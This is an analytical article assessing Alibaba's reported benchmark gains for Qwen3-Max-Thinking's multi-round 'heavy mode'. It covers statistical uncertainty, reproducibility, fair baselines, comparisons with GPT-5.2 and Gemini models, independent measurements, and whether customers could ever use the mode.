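Some questions will switch between right and wrong at random, so c is unlikely to be zero. Hariri and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B answer each of 3,600 graduate-level questions 80 times at its highest effort setting. It got 341 questions right every time and 650 wrong every time. Its results on the other 72% varied between attempts. Aggregation reduces this variation but does not remove it.

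Researchers with data from several runs can compare each question's success rate under the two methods, which makes the paired test more sensitive. Alibaba could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing the result for each question in each run.

The five results together are more convincing than any one of them. If the method made no difference, all five comparisons would favour it only once in 32 times. That calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, although the two HLE tests share their questions, and that Alibaba chose the five tests before seeing the results. The method probably does beat Alibaba's baseline on tests like these, but most of these scores fit a one-point advantage about as well as a three-point one.

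### What a good rerun would require

Hariri and colleagues distinguish two meanings of reproducibility. An exact replay recreates the same attempts from the same random seeds, software and hardware. An independent rerun generates new attempts to check whether the score stays about the same, so unlike a replay, it shows how much the score depends on luck.

Each rerun of Alibaba's method would have to start from round one. Resampling only the last round understates how much the score varies, because every attempt in a later round reads the same record, so the attempts can succeed or fail together. For example, if a record contains a false "settled" claim and all four attempts in the last round are wrong, drawing more attempts from that round would make the system look reliably bad at the question, although a fresh first round might have produced a better record. A good record can likewise make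 the system look reliably right.

The study also separates comparisons on a shared set of attempts from comparisons of complete systems. A shared set works well for comparing a vote with a scorer, because both choose from the same answers, but it cannot test experience extraction, which affects what the model writes next. Each complete system has to generate its own attempts within the same budget, which must cover ordinary generation, discarded attempts, scoring and choosing the final answer. Under this rule, the tokens used to write the experience would count towards Alibaba's "roughly the same token consumption".

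The choice of baseline also matters. Hariri and colleagues tested several selection rules on the same 80 attempts by Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking at each of 120 competition problems. A single attempt was right 75.6% of the time. Voting scored 78.3%, but choosing the attempt whose tokens had the highest average log probability under the model scored only 65.8%. Because the attempts were identical, the 12.5-point difference came from the selection rule alone.

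Alibaba's parallel baseline does not look unusually weak, at least on HLE with tools. Zoom's leaderboard lists ordinary and heavy-mode scores for three other systems on the same question set. Heavy mode added 6.1 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, 5.8 for Grok 4 and 5.4 for Tongyi-DeepResearch, another Alibaba model. Alibaba's parallel baseline added 6.0 points, and the experience method raised the gain to 8.5. The extra 2.5 points are harder to dismiss because they seem to come on top of a typical heavy-mode gain, although the developers may have used very different amounts of computation.

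### The comparison with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro

The most widely repeated comparison from the launch was between Qwen3-Max-Thinking's heavy-mode score of 58.3 on HLE with tools and the ordinary scores of GPT-5.2 Thinking (45.5) and Gemini 3 Pro (45.8). VentureBeat instead used Qwen's ordinary score of 49.8, which is a fairer comparison.

Qwen's 12.8-point lead over GPT-5.2 Thinking consists of a 4.3-point lead in ordinary use, 6.0 points added by parallel sampling and 2.5 added by experience extraction. Experience extraction therefore accounts for about a fifth of the lead.

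OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking at "xhigh", its highest effort setting, and Alibaba Cloud names that setting in its news article. But higher effort in an ordinary run is different from combining several attempts over several rounds. Neither company reports how many tokens it used per question, so the difference between their token budgets is unknown.

Comparing heavy modes with one another is more informative. OpenAI sells GPT-5.2 Pro for harder questions, at twelve times the price per token. Google's equivalent, Deep Think, explores several hypotheses in parallel. Subscribers could use it from 4 December 2025, more than seven weeks before Alibaba's launch (Doshi, 2025, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* gives scores for a stronger version from February 2026.

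| System | GPQA Diamond | HLE | HLE with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 92.4 | 34.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.2 | 36.6 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.9 | 37.5 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, December 2025 | – | 41.0 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think, February 2026 | – | 48.4 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking, single run | 87.4 | 30.2 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking, heavy mode | 92.8 | 36.5 | 58.3 |

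On HLE without tools, Qwen's heavy mode was about level with GPT-5.2 Pro, one point behind the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro and 4.5 points behind the December 2025 version of Deep Think. With tools, it was well ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro. Alibaba's table lists 35.5 for GPT-5.2 Thinking without tools, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind both report 34.5.

Qwen's lead depends more on tools than on heavy mode. In single runs, tools raised Qwen's HLE score by 19.6 points, compared with 11.0 for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 8.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen may have been better at searching, but test conditions could also explain part of the difference.

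The question sets probably differed. Zoom lists the scores of 45.5 and 45.8 under the full set, which includes questions with images, and notes that models generally do worse on it than on the text-only set. Among the four systems on the leaderboard with scores for both, the text-only score is higher by 1.5 points for Kimi K2.6 Thinking, 1.6 for Kimi K2.5 Thinking, 2.2 for Zoom's own system and 6.3 for Grok 4's heavy mode. A difference of that size could account for much of Qwen's lead of about four points in ordinary use, but it would not remove the lead in heavy mode. Subtracting the largest gap, 6.3 points, from Qwen's 58.3 gives 52.0, which is still above GPT-5.2 Pro but below the February 2026 version of Deep Think.

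Search engines have also indexed copies of HLE, so a model with web access may find the answers online. Zoom marks systems whose developers mention filtering their searches. All three models have this mark, but it does not guarantee that the filters work. A multi-round method is more exposed to leaks than a parallel one, because if one attempt finds a leaked answer in the first round, the record can pass it to every attempt in the next. In a parallel system, the leaked answer would count as only one vote and could be outvoted.

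Alibaba Cloud claims more broadly that its test-time scaling surpasses Gemini 3 Pro on key reasoning benchmarks. This holds for four of the five tests. On two of them, IMO-AnswerBench and HLE with tools, Qwen was already ahead without test-time scaling. On GPQA and LiveCodeBench, parallel sampling alone fell short of Gemini's 91.9 and 90.7. Experience extraction put Qwen ahead by 0.9 points on GPQA, which is fewer than two questions, and by 0.7 points on LiveCodeBench.

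### Independent results from Artificial Analysis

Three days after the launch, Artificial Analysis published its own results. Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 40 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. This was eight points higher than the preview version's score and the same as MiniMax-M2.1's. DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 scored 42, and Kimi K2.5 scored 47.

Alibaba reports more favorable results, with Qwen3-Max-Thinking beating DeepSeek V3.2 on 17 of 19 benchmarks. Alibaba and Artificial Analysis used different tests, so their results do not contradict each other. Artificial Analysis also measured professional tasks such as preparing presentations and analysis, where Qwen was slightly behind DeepSeek, and factual knowledge, where it was well behind.

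Alibaba's and Artificial Analysis's results agree quite well where they can be compared. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, Artificial Analysis measured 71% and Alibaba reported 70.9%. On HLE, Artificial Analysis measured 26% for Qwen, below Alibaba's 30.2%, but it also measured 22% for DeepSeek V3.2, below the 25.1% in Alibaba's table. So Artificial Analysis's test conditions probably explain most of the gap, and Qwen's lead over DeepSeek is similar in both sets of results.

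These results are for the model's ordinary thinking mode. Artificial Analysis does not mention heavy mode, and the token count is also too low for it. Qwen3-Max-Thinking generated 86 million tokens for the whole index, about as many as Kimi K2.5 with 89 million, whereas sixteen attempts per question would have taken well over a billion. The index score is therefore no evidence against experience extraction, but it does measure the model that the method builds on.

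On AA-Omniscience, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones but not refusals to answer, Qwen scored −34, against −23 for DeepSeek V3.2 and −11 for Kimi K2.5. A score that far below zero means Qwen gave many more wrong answers than right ones. A model that guesses so readily may also put false facts into its record in heavy mode. Web search would help with this, which may be one reason Qwen does much better on HLE with tools.

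### Whether anyone could use heavy mode

There is no sign that customers could ever switch heavy mode on. The launch post offers no way to do so. Alibaba Cloud's developer guide *Deep thinking*, last updated nine days after the launch, describes one mode in which developers can turn thinking on or off and another in which the model always thinks. A list of models from spring 2026 has columns for the thinking budget, tools and batch processing, but none for heavy mode. Alibaba might have run extra rounds without showing them to customers, but that would have multiplied its costs at an unchanged price, and the token count from Artificial Analysis suggests that it did not.

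Early hands-on reports also seem to describe the ordinary mode. 36Kr had the model program a balloon-shooting game controlled by hand gestures, draw a pelican on a bicycle, and research which shares rising memory prices had affected. For the last task, the model searched the web, did calculations, made charts and finished its report in less than a minute, which is hardly enough time for several rounds of long attempts.

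No independent test of heavy mode has been found either. Zoom's leaderboard includes the heavy modes of other models, but for Qwen3-Max-Thinking it lists only the ordinary mode's score of 49.8. All five heavy-mode gains therefore come only from Alibaba's own measurements.

An outsider could at least have tested an imitation of the method by running the rounds through the API. In the earlier price example, sixteen attempts at a problem cost $2.88 with a vote and $3.50 in four rounds with notes. Running both methods once on all 400 IMO-AnswerBench problems would therefore cost about $2,550, and four runs would cost about $10,200, which a research group could afford. The test would show whether this kind of method works with Qwen3-Max-Thinking, but a failure would not refute Alibaba's results, since the company's extraction prompt or training might be better.

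### Later Qwen models

Public descriptions of three later Qwen models do not mention experience extraction. The highlights of Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5 include a more efficient architecture, larger-scale reinforcement learning and support for 201 languages. According to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, Alibaba explained that model's training in terms of tasks, the software around the model and the programs that check its work. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* summarises release notes about reinforcement learning for long tasks and about teaching the model to check its output visually. Alibaba may still use experience extraction internally or have built it into training. Public information does not show whether Qwen4-Max, the flagship since November 2026, has a version of it.

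Alibaba does document rising limits on reasoning in a single attempt. Qwen3-Max-Thinking could reason for up to 81,920 tokens. Alibaba Cloud lists a limit of about 128,000 for the preview of Qwen3.6-Max, and the limit for Qwen3.8-Max is 262,000. Qwen3.8-Max also lets developers choose among four levels of reasoning effort. Both Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max can keep their reasoning text from one turn of a conversation to the next, which context windows of a million tokens make practical. This is closer to passing on raw trajectories than to extracting experience, but it serves a different purpose because the turns are parts of a conversation or a long task, not repeated attempts at one question.

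### How the scores compare with newer models

Newer models soon matched much of heavy mode's gain. In May 2026, Qwen3.7-Max scored 53.5 on the text-only version of HLE with tools, 3.7 points more than the single run in January. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reached 58.7 on the full set on 5 March, less than six weeks after Alibaba reported 58.3 on the text-only set, which was probably easier. By late July, Claude Mythos Preview led Zoom's full-set list with 64.7, just ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 64.5. No system on Zoom's text-only list had reached 58.3, but the strongest models appear only on the full-set list.

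The change is larger without tools. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%, more than twice the 26% the firm measured for Qwen3-Max-Thinking in January. Heavy mode had raised Qwen's own HLE score by 6.3 points. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 with newer versions, most recently Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates to 9 November.

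Artificial Analysis' overall index is less useful for tracking this progress because the firm changes the tests in it. Qwen3.7-Max scored 56.6 on a version with ten tests and 47 on a later version with nine. The January score of 40 is comparable only with scores from the same version.
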